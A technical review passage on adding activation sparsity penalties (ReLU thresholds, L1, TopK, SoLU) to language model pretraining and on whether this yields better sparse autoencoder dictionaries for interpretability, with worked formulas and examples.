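# Activation sparsity penalties in language model pretraining and their effect on sparse autoencoder quality

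## What would it mean for sparse training to improve a dictionary?

A language model turns each token it reads (a word or a piece of one) into long lists of numbers called activations. Developers can add an activation sparsity penalty to the model's training loss so that most of those numbers are zero on any given token. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, the dictionary. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. The open question is whether a model trained with the penalty yields a better dictionary than one trained without it.

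### Neurons, features and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer gives each token a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that for the MLP, in the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*,

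$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

A token's vector at any depth is its starting vector plus everything the earlier blocks have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers.

In its simplest form the MLP computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x),$$

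where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each row of $V_{\text{in}}$ belongs to one hidden unit, an MLP neuron. The product of that row with $x$ determines how strongly the neuron fires, and the matching column of $V_{\text{out}}$ is the vector that the neuron then adds to the stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many recent models use a gated MLP instead, in which, as Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write it, a neuron's activation is the product $\sigma(g)\,u$ of two separate readings of the input, one of them passed through an activation function. That function is usually a smooth relative of ReLU, and smooth functions almost never output an exact zero.

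Ideally each neuron would stand for one feature, a property of the input that the model represents. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) gives past tense, character names and sentiment as examples. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. They have no agreed formal definition of a feature beyond that, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts this gap among the most significant open questions in the field.

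Many neurons fall short of the ideal. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. How polysemantic a neuron appears depends partly on which of its activations one examines. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, a neuron's strongest activations can be quite coherent while its weaker ones mix several topics.

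The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out on very small networks. A layer in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this can work. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best way to fit all three is an equilateral triangle, with unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

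$$w_1=(1,\,0),\quad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation vector is $(1,0)$. Its dot products with the three directions are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and a ReLU turns these into $1, 0, 0$, which are the correct feature strengths. If the first and second features occur together, the dot products are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so both features come out at half strength. If all three occur together, their vectors cancel and the activation vector is zero.

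Whether storing a third feature is worth the interference depends on how often features coincide. If each feature occurs independently on one token in a hundred, two or more coincide on about three tokens in ten thousand. If each occurs on half of all tokens, two or more coincide on half of all tokens. Superposition therefore suits rare features, which are plentiful in language. It also produces polysemanticity, since the first coordinate of the toy layer changes in response to all three features. The toy networks prove that superposition can happen, but it is an inference that large language models rely on it, and most of the methods below depend on that inference.

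### The sparse autoencoder

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a long unknown list, one can try to recover the list from a large sample of vectors. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning. The SAE is a cheap approximate way of doing it, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues applied to language models at about the same time. The version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use as their baseline has an encoder and a decoder:

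$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector from some fixed place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer or the neurons of one MLP. The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. The encoder's output $z$ usually has many more entries than $x$; for an MLP of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with anything from 512 to 131,072 of them. Each entry is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction in the dictionary. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents to give $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction. (Many papers call latents "features". The separate word is worth keeping, because whether a given latent matches a feature that the model really uses is something to find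 out.)

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than input dimensions could reconstruct $x$ in infinitely many ways, most of which would activate every latent and be uninterpretable. The SAE could lower the penalty without changing its output by halving every latent and doubling every dictionary direction, so designers fix the length of the directions. The penalty reduces the number of active latents, but as a side effect it also pulls the remaining ones towards zero.

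TopK avoids that by changing the encoder to $z=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}}))$, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and zeroes the rest, so the loss is only the reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes other designs that spread the budget of active latents over a batch of tokens (BatchTopK) or learn an activation threshold (JumpReLU).

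In the triangle example, an SAE with three latents would do well. If its encoder rows and decoder columns were both $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, with no offsets, it would return each feature correctly whenever that feature occurred alone.

A transcoder has the same wide, sparse architecture as an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of a block, usually an MLP, from the block's input. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this training target is the only difference between the two, and that it makes a transcoder approximate the block's computation rather than represent the result, as an SAE does.

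### Measuring the dictionary

To say that a dictionary is good is to say several things at once, and each has its own number.

*L0* is the average number of nonzero latents per token. In a TopK SAE it is $k$; with an L1 penalty it falls as $\lambda$ rises. A lower L0 leaves fewer latents to read for each token but usually makes the reconstruction less accurate, so a reconstruction error means little without the corresponding L0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, recommends comparing methods across L0 values from 20 to 200.

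*Normalised MSE* is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation, which is to say by the variance of the activations:

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than the guess. Some papers call the same quantity the fraction of variance unexplained. The division is essential for sparse training because a penalty on activations tends to make them smaller as well as rarer. If every activation in a model shrank by half, the raw error of an equally good SAE would fall to a quarter, and the dictionary would appear to have improved when only the scale of the activations had changed.

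The third measure is how much of the model's performance survives when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. One runs the model with $\hat{x}$ substituted for $x$ and records how much worse it predicts the next token. Karvonen and colleagues report this as *loss recovered*,

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ its loss with the activation set to zero. The fraction can flatter. Say a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.35 with the reconstruction and to 10 with zeros. The SAE then recovers 95 per cent of the loss, yet an increase of 0.35 is a serious loss of ability in a language model. Wiping out the residual stream does so much damage that almost anything looks good beside it. For this reason Gao and colleagues prefer to ask how much training compute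 would produce a model with the same worsened loss.

None of these numbers bears directly on whether a person can understand a latent. For that, researchers mostly use an *automated interpretability score*. A language model reads passages on which the latent fires and writes a short description of it, such as "legal terms". A judge model then receives only the description and some new passages, and predicts which of them activate the latent. In the form that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives, the score over $M$ passages is

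$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m=y_m],$$

the share on which the prediction $\hat{y}_m$ matches the fact $y_m$. If half the passages are active ones, guessing earns 0.5. The same procedure works on a model's own neurons.

Scores from different papers often can't be compared because the scoring methods differ. Cunningham and colleagues used an earlier method, the correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths, for which chance is about 0. In the "fuzzing" variant from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Vague explanations can also score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" still scored high under the correlation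 method. How well a vague explanation scores depends a good deal on whether the test includes near misses, such as other uses of "stop".

### Sparsity of activations, latents and weights

The word "sparse" has three uses in this subject. The first, activation sparsity, is a property of the language model. It is the share of a layer's activations that are zero on a given token. If 8 neurons fire in a layer of 8,192, activation sparsity there is 99.9 per cent, and a different 8 may fire on the next token. Developers induce it during training through an L1 penalty, a top-k rule or the choice of activation function.

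The analyst chooses the sparsity of an SAE's latents, its L0. They can train an SAE with an L0 of 32 on a completely dense model, and most published SAEs are of roughly that kind. The L1 penalty has the same form in language model pretraining and SAE training, but in the SAE it acts on $z$ and does not change the language model.

Weight sparsity means that many of a model's parameters are zero, which removes the corresponding connections for every token. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections. Their models also have mild activation sparsity, with one activation in four nonzero at the points where they impose it, so it is hard to attribute a model's behaviour to either kind of sparsity alone. Mixture-of-experts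 models, which route each token through a few of many MLP blocks, are weight-dense in the paper's terms because nearly all their weights are nonzero.

Even a claim about activation sparsity has to specify which activations are sparse. An MLP neuron can be exactly zero because an activation function acts on it alone. No such function acts on individual coordinates of the residual stream, so one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. These coordinates are rarely exactly zero, so the weight-sparsity paper measures the stream's sparsity by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values lie near zero and a few are very large. This matters for dictionary quality because many SAEs are trained on the residual stream, and a penalty on MLP neurons does not determine how sparse the stream becomes.

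### During training or afterwards

Researchers can deal with superposition in two basic ways. They can shape the model during training so that it has little or no superposition and its neurons can be read directly, or they can train it for performance alone and decompose its activations afterwards with a dictionary. The second approach leaves the model's abilities intact, but the dictionary has to disentangle whatever superposition training produced, and researchers need another network for each place in the model they want to examine.

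In *Toy Models*, Elhage and colleagues also proposed combining these approaches. They suggested that even if superposition is too useful to remove, it may be possible to train models with less of it, "which are then easier to decode". They reasoned that a well-trained model should use superposition up to the point where slightly more or less makes no difference to its loss, so a light L1 penalty should reduce superposition a little with almost no increase in loss. Anthropic's researchers later gave up on sparse architectures as a complete solution, but sparse training might still be useful as preparation for an SAE.

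"Easier to decode" can mean that an SAE reconstructs activations better, with a lower normalised MSE and a smaller rise in the model's loss at the same L0. It can also mean that the latents are easier for people and judge models to interpret. These often go together, but neither implies the other. Karvonen and colleagues regard the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. In their extreme example, an SAE with unlimited latents could assign a separate latent to every activation vector and reach perfect reconstruction at an L0 of 1 without explaining anything.

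Sparse training makes a more ordinary version of this possible. In the earlier example, 8 of a layer's 8,192 neurons fire. An SAE with one latent per neuron could copy that layer without error at an L0 of 8, which no SAE could come close to on a dense layer of the same width. Its latents would be exactly as intelligible as the neurons, so if a neuron fired on both citations and Korean text, its latent would too. Sparse training could also conceivably do the opposite and produce a dictionary whose latents are easier to describe but which leaves more of the activations unexplained.

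## How is a model made to use few activations while it trains?

Matrix multiplication almost never gives an exact zero, so the zeros in a language model's activations have to come from a nonlinear step. Activation functions, L1 penalties and top-k rules differ in how they produce these zeros and in how they affect the size of the nonzero activations, which an SAE trained later has to reconstruct.

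### ReLU and the distribution of its inputs

The number that enters a neuron's ReLU, its pre-activation $z$, varies from token to token. If its values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the neuron's share of zeros is

$$P(\text{ReLU}(z)=0)=\Phi(-\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A mean of zero gives 50 per cent zeros. A mean of $-1.28\sigma$ gives 90 per cent, and $-2.33\sigma$ gives 99 per cent.

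*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that about half of ReLU outputs are nonzero at random initialisation, and that the share is much lower after training without any penalty. Ordinary training therefore lowers many pre-activations, which it can do through a learned offset or, in a model without offsets, by turning a neuron's input weights away from the average input.

Developers can also move the threshold by using a shifted ReLU, which computes $\max(0, z-\tau)$. *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations* (Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues, 2024) gives the threshold for a target sparsity $s$ as $\tau=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(s)$ when inputs have mean zero. For 90 per cent zeros, that is again $1.28\sigma$. Real pre-activations follow the formula only roughly. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) describes fine-tuning a Llama model with $\text{ReLU}(z-1)$, which would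 zero 84 per cent of standard normal inputs but zeroed about 95 per cent in the model. Accuracy was about the same as with the unshifted ReLU.

A large shift in the ReLU can make a deep network untrainable from scratch. Price and colleagues found that, with a shifted ReLU, the weight scale at initialisation that best preserves small differences between inputs also makes the variance of the pre-activations unstable. If the variance drifts slightly above its equilibrium, it grows exponentially with depth. Capping the activations at a maximum value fixed this instability. With the cap, fully connected networks kept full accuracy at 85 per cent sparsity. Convolutional networks kept it at 70 per cent but lost four points at 85 per cent. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each block, which should limit such growth, but their experiments did not include transformers.

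### The L1 penalty

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, use a simple recipe. They put ReLU in the MLPs and add the average absolute activation to the language modelling loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+c\cdot\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|h^{l}_{t,n}\right|.$$

Here $h^{l}_{t,n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ on token $t$, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The value of $c$ means little without the formula, because summing over the 5,632 neurons in each layer of their 1.5-billion-parameter model, instead of averaging, would require a $c$ 5,632 times smaller for the same effect.

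In a simple MLP, where $h=\text{ReLU}(z)$, the gradient of the penalty with respect to one pre-activation is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}=\begin{cases} c/(LTN) & \text{if } z>0,\\ 0 & \text{if } z<0.\end{cases}$$

The penalty pushes down equally on all active neurons and not at all on inactive ones. The push is the same whether a neuron's activation is 0.01 or 10, and whether or not the model's prediction depends on it. A neuron stays active only if the gradient from the language modelling loss opposes this push.

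Suppose the language modelling loss near a neuron's best activation $a^*$ is $\tfrac12(a-a^*)^2$, and the penalty adds $0.5a$. The total is lowest at $\max(a^*-0.5,\,0)$, so a neuron whose best activation is 3 settles at 2.5, and one whose best activation is 0.4 settles at zero. The penalty removes weak activations and shrinks strong ones, as it does with the latents of an SAE.

In a real model, the penalty acts on weights, which all tokens share. Its gradient on a neuron's input weights is the constant above times the sum of the inputs on which the neuron fired. The penalty therefore pushes harder on a neuron that fires often than on one that fires rarely, even if the frequent firing is useful.

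### The rescaling loophole

The L1 penalty measures the size of activations, which a model can reduce without setting any of them to zero. Since $\text{ReLU}(rz)=r\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive number $r$, a model can divide a neuron's input weights and any bias by 10 and multiply its output weights by 10 without changing its output. A neuron that had an activation of 2 and added $2v$ to the residual stream now has an activation of 0.2 and adds $0.2\times10v$, which is the same vector. Rescaling every neuron this way divides the L1 term by 10 but doesn't change the function the model computes or which activations are zero.

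Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, works against this. If the neuron's input and output weights each started with length 1, their squared lengths add up to 2 before the change and to 100.01 after it. *Nonconvex regularization for sparse neural networks* (2020) uses the same property of ReLU to show that penalties on both sets of weights single out one best scaling. With an L1 penalty as well, that best scaling moves. Let $r$ multiply the input weights and $1/r$ the output weights, let $d$ be the strength of the decay, and let $p$ be the L1 cost of the neuron at its original scale. The part of the loss that depends on $r$ is

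$$\frac{d}{2}\left(r^2+\frac{1}{r^2}\right)+p\,r .$$

Without the L1 term, the minimum is at $r=1$. It moves to about 0.82 if $p=d$ and to about 0.46 if $p=10d$, so weight decay limits the loophole but doesn't close it. The calculation is only approximate for most language models, because AdamW, the usual optimiser, applies weight decay as a separate step. Cetin and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 0.1 and also counted nonzero activations, which rescaling cannot change. A falling L1 norm alone would not show that the model had become sparser.

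In a gated MLP the L1 term acts on a product, which Cetin and colleagues write as $h=h_u h_g$, with the gate $h_g=\text{ReLU}(xW_g)$ and the linear projection $h_u=xW_u$. The derivative of $|h|$ with respect to an open gate is $|h_u|$, so the pressure on the gate varies with $h_u$ and almost vanishes when $h_u$ is small. Training can also lower the penalty by shrinking $h_u$ while the gate stays open, which makes the activation small but not zero. Because $h_u$ is linear, one can divide $W_u$ by 10 and multiply the output matrix by 10 without changing the function, even if the gate is smooth. If a developer penalised only the gate, $W_u$ could grow to compensate and leave $h$ unchanged. Cetin and colleagues counted all 5,632 neurons as nonzero in a comparison model with a smooth gate, SiLU.

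A model can lower the L1 penalty by shrinking all its activations, and normalisation prevents this only if it is applied to the activations before the penalty. The L1 term then applies to a vector of fixed length, so training can reduce it only by concentrating the vector in fewer entries. Normalising after the penalty makes shrinking easier, because it restores the original scale and the output weights need not grow. Most transformers normalise the vector that enters the MLP, which fixes the scale of $x$ but still lets the model shrink the input weights.

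Another way to get that effect is to penalise a ratio. The Hoyer penalty, in the form that *Hoyer regularizer is all you need for ultra low-latency spiking neural networks* (2022) applies to activations, is

$$H(h)=\left(\frac{\lVert h\rVert_1}{\lVert h\rVert_2}\right)^2 .$$

The vectors $(3,1)$ and $(0.3,0.1)$ both score 1.6 under the Hoyer penalty. The penalty pushes down entries below $\lVert h\rVert_2^2/\lVert h\rVert_1$ and pushes up entries above it. For $(3,1)$ this threshold is 2.5, so the 3 grows and the 1 shrinks, whereas L1 would shrink both. *Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (2026) compares the two penalties in a network made of several sub-networks. L1 cut activity almost to zero in some sub-networks and barely changed it in the most active ones, while the Hoyer penalty cut activity in the most active ones by more than 20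 per cent. Both papers study spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses, so their results are a reason to try the ratio in language models but not evidence that it would work there.

### TopK and AbsTopK

TopK makes the number of active units a design choice. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, define it as

$$\text{TopK}(z)_i=\begin{cases} f(z_i) & \text{if } z_i\ge\tau_k(z),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

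where $\tau_k(z)$ is the $k$-th largest entry of $z$ and $f$ is an ordinary activation function such as ReLU. AbsTopK ranks the entries by absolute value instead. With $k=2$, TopK with no further activation function turns $(3.1,\,-4.0,\,0.5,\,2.2)$ into $(3.1,\,0,\,0,\,2.2)$, and AbsTopK turns it into $(3.1,\,-4.0,\,0,\,0)$. AbsTopK suits places in the network where large negative values carry as much information as large positive ones. It is the rule behind the mild activation sparsity in the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues.

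TopK sets the same limit of $k$ active units for every token, though fewer are active if $f$ is ReLU and fewer than $k$ entries are positive. An L1 penalty lets the number vary with the input. In the most heavily penalised model that Cetin and colleagues trained, fewer than one neuron per layer was active on average, but a small fraction of tokens still activated several hundred. TopK would give those tokens the same $k$ as a predictable fragment of a web address.

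TopK adds no term to the loss, so it does not shrink the activations it keeps. Rescaling every neuron by the same factor does not change which ones are kept, but rescaling a single neuron can, because TopK ranks neurons by activation and ignores the length of their output vectors. For example, a neuron that fires at 3 with an output vector of length 0.1 ranks above one that fires at 1 with an output vector of length 5, although the first contributes only 0.3 to the residual stream and the second would have contributed 5.

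Exact TopK is slow on the hardware used for training, because finding the largest entries involves sorting. You, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spark Transformer*, put the possible slowdown at a factor of ten. Their substitute, statistical top-k, estimates a threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the layer's scores on the current token:

$$\theta=\text{mean}(z)+\text{std}(z)\cdot\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right).$$

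This threshold, $\theta$, plays the same role as the one in the shifted ReLU, but it is recalculated for each token. Keeping 8 per cent of the neurons, as their model does, requires a $\theta$ about 1.41 standard deviations above the mean. The method subtracts $\theta$ from the activations it keeps, which reintroduces some shrinkage, and the number it keeps is only approximately $k$.

### Dead neurons and resampling

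TopK sets a neuron's output to zero when its pre-activation is not among the k largest, and a small change in the pre-activation would not alter that. The neuron therefore gets no gradient on that token, just as a ReLU neuron gets none when its pre-activation is negative. This is harmless if the neuron is selected on other tokens, but a neuron that is never selected gets no gradient at all. Weight decay, if used, then keeps shrinking its weights, which makes it less likely to be selected later. It may still become active if changes in earlier layers shift its inputs. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) shows that some units that are off throughout the first training batch turn on later, more of them in the higher layers.

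Dead neurons are common at high sparsity. At the coefficient that Cetin and colleagues recommend, more than 30 per cent of neurons were dead, meaning inactive on all of the roughly one million tokens in a training step. Most died within about the first thousand steps, as sparsity settled. Korznikov and colleagues use a stricter criterion, counting a neuron as dead if it fires on fewer than one token in a million. They found 22.9 per cent dead in a TopK model with 16,384 neurons per layer and $k=8$, and 3.5 per cent with 8,192 neurons and the same $k$.

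Dead neurons count as zeros on every token and so raise the measured activation sparsity, but in these models the effect is small. Cetin and colleagues report an average of 29 active neurons out of 5,632, or 0.5 per cent. If 30 per cent of the neurons are dead, the active ones are still only 0.7 per cent of the rest. The loss of width matters more, since such a layer computes with about 3,900 neurons instead of 5,632.

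Resampling, the usual remedy for dead neurons, comes from SAE training. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that resets a dead latent's direction towards the activation vector that the SAE currently reconstructs worst. A language model's MLP has no reconstruction target, so there is no obvious vector to reset a dead neuron towards. Korznikov and colleagues instead give new random weights, every 1,000 steps, to each neuron that fires on fewer than five tokens in a million. The dead neurons in their final models are the ones that remain despite this resampling.

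Cetin and colleagues tried a gentler version. After every training step they replace the gate weights of each dead neuron $j$ by a mixture of old weights and noise:

$$W_g[:,j]\leftarrow 0.9\,W_g[:,j]+0.1\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,0.02^2).$$

This removed nearly all dead neurons. The average number of active neurons stayed at 29, and the loss rose only from 2.297 to 2.298. An L1 penalty therefore doesn't have to produce dead neurons, at least in the one model tested.

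One can also give the losers a gradient. *Q-Sparse* (2024) applies the straight-through estimator, which uses the TopK mask when the model computes its output and ignores it when gradients flow back. Without the estimator, gradients in the lowest layers were much smaller, even with half of the entries kept. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) has a graded variant for small add-on modules. If $m$ is the hard mask of zeros and ones and $\tilde m=k\,\text{softmax}(z/\tau)$ is a soft one, with a temperature $\tau$ that controls how sharp it is, the module multiplies its activations by

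$$g=m+\tilde m-\text{stopgrad}(\tilde m).$$

The last two terms cancel in the output, so the zeros remain exact. Backpropagation treats the subtracted term as a constant and passes the gradient through $\tilde m$, so every unit receives some gradient, and those that were nearly selected receive more.

### From dense to sparse

Training can also begin dense and become sparse later. Takahashi and colleagues found that this greatly improved convergence. Their annealed activation function is

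$$y=\alpha f(z)+(1-\alpha)\left(f(z)\odot\mathbf{1}_{\{z\ge\tau_k(z)\}}\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\alpha$ falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 20 per cent of training, or 4,000 of their 20,000 steps. A winner outputs $f(z_i)$ throughout. A loser outputs $\alpha f(z_i)$ and receives a gradient scaled by the same $\alpha$. The number of nonzero entries does not fall gradually during this phase. Losers become fainter, and all of them reach exact zero only when $\alpha$ does.

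Gao and colleagues also use annealing, but on the weights. They lower the number of nonzero weights linearly over the first half of training. For an L1 penalty, the equivalent is to raise the coefficient slowly. Cetin and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps without a penalty and then increased it over the next 5,000. This prevented almost all dead neurons but left the model much less sparse than applying the penalty from the start. Even with a coefficient of $3\times10^{-4}$, fifteen times the recommended one, an average of 108 neurons remained active, and higher values made training unstable.

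### Soft competition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted neurons to compete without a hard cutoff. Their activation function, SoLU, is

$$\text{SoLU}(z)=z\odot\text{softmax}(z),$$

where softmax turns the layer's pre-activations into positive weights that sum to 1, most of which go to the largest entries. Applied to $(4,1,4,1)$ it gives about $(1.9,\,0.02,\,1.9,\,0.02)$. It also favours concentrated vectors over spread-out ones. The vector $(4,0,0,0)$ comes out as about $(3.8,0,0,0)$, while $(1,1,1,1)$, with the same total, shrinks to a quarter in every entry.

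Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so SoLU returns zero only where its input was already zero. Every neuron can keep learning, but counting active neurons requires choosing a cutoff. SoLU also has no $k$ or coefficient to set, and the strength of the competition among neurons depends on the scale of the pre-activations, which the model learns.

SoLU alone hurt performance, and Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm after it, a step that subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of its input, so it cancels the softmax's denominator:

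$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(z))=\text{LN}(z\odot e^{z}).$$

A pattern that SoLU suppressed for being spread over many neurons can therefore return at full strength. Elhage and colleagues came to believe that superposition in these small activations accounted for part of the recovered performance. They interpret the activations before the LayerNorm, where the pattern still looks negligible, but the rest of the model receives the restored pattern.

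### Where the zeros go

MLP neurons are the natural place for all these methods to impose sparsity, because their activation function gives the layer what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out. Cetin, Korznikov, You and their colleagues all use MLP neurons for this.

Gao and colleagues also apply AbsTopK to the vector that each block reads from the residual stream, the vector it writes back, and the query, key and value vectors inside attention. For the reads, they replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square without subtracting its mean, so coordinates that are zero in the stream stay zero after normalisation.

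Sparse writes can still add up to a dense stream. Most of their models have eight layers, and so sixteen blocks, and each block writes to a quarter of the coordinates. If each block's coordinates were independent of the others', only $0.75^{16}$, or 1 per cent, of the coordinates would remain unwritten after the last block. An SAE trained on the stream of such a model would still have dense vectors as its input.

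Takahashi and colleagues sparsify the residual stream itself. In all but the last two layers, they keep only the 64 largest of the hidden state's 1,024 or 2,048 entries. Later layers lose the other entries, which an ordinary stream would pass on. Because the model has to carry whatever it will need later in so few coordinates, they widen the stream to compensate.

With a constraint of this kind, the model's residual stream can no longer be rotated freely. Without it, the language modelling loss is the same whether a feature lies along one coordinate axis or is spread over a thousand coordinates. *ARO* (2026) explains that the stream can be rotated without changing the loss because RMSNorm commutes with rotations, as long as the same rotation is used in the embeddings, in every layer and at the output.

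Rotating a vector can change its L1 penalty. The vector $(1,0)$ has an L1 norm of 1; rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes $(0.71,\,0.71)$, which has the same length but an L1 norm of 1.41. In 1,024 dimensions, a unit vector in a random direction has an L1 norm of about 25. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, notes that among norms computed entry by entry in this way, only L2, the ordinary length, is unaffected by rotation. TopK also depends on the axes, since rotating a vector changes which entries are largest. A penalty on the residual stream therefore rewards the model for aligning its features with otherwise arbitrary axes.

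Even without a sparsity penalty, the axes of a trained model are not completely arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why trained transformers favour some coordinates of the residual stream. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes and tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimiser, which adjusts its step size separately for each dimension. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* supports this explanation with a 12-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories. The model had no privileged basis in the stream when it was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. The privileged basis is a side effect of how Adam searches for a solution, whereas a sparsity constraint changes which solutions count as good.

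| Method | Usual place | Exact zeros? | Tuning knob | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, plain or shifted | MLP neurons | Yes | Threshold, if shifted | Sparsity left to training; large shifts can destabilise deep networks |
| L1 penalty with ReLU | MLP neurons | Yes | Coefficient $c$ | Shrinks useful activations; rescaling; dead neurons |
| TopK | MLP neurons or residual stream | Yes | $k$ | No gradient to losers; dead neurons; same budget for every token |
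| Statistical top-k | MLP neurons | Yes | Target $k$ | Count only approximate; shrinks survivors |
| AbsTopK | MLP neurons, attention vectors, residual reads and writes | Yes | $k$ | No gradient to losers; stream stays dense |
| SoLU | MLP neurons | No | None; the model learns the scale | Later LayerNorm restores suppressed patterns |

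## Why might sparser activations help a dictionary, and why might they not?

Features are easiest to recover from activations when few are active at once and their directions barely overlap. A sparsity penalty during pretraining could bring a model closer to both conditions. But the penalty acts on neurons, which don't necessarily correspond to features, so a layer can become sparse without becoming easier to understand.

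### Conditions for recovering a sparse code

Suppose a layer stores its features along directions of length 1, and $k$ of them are active on a token. The coherence $\mu$ is the largest absolute dot product between any two of the directions. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, proved that two standard algorithms find exactly the right features, at the right strengths, whenever

$$k<\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1\mu\right).$$

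Orthogonal matching pursuit repeatedly selects the direction that best matches what is left of the vector, then refits all the directions it has selected. Basis pursuit finds the exact representation with the smallest L1 norm. With $\mu=0.1$ the bound is 5.5, so both algorithms recover any combination of up to five active features. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, $\mu=\tfrac12$ and the bound is 1.5, so recovery is guaranteed for only one active feature. Recovery can fail with two because $w_1+w_2=-w_3$, which makes the third feature at strength $-1$ the sparsest description of the first two together.

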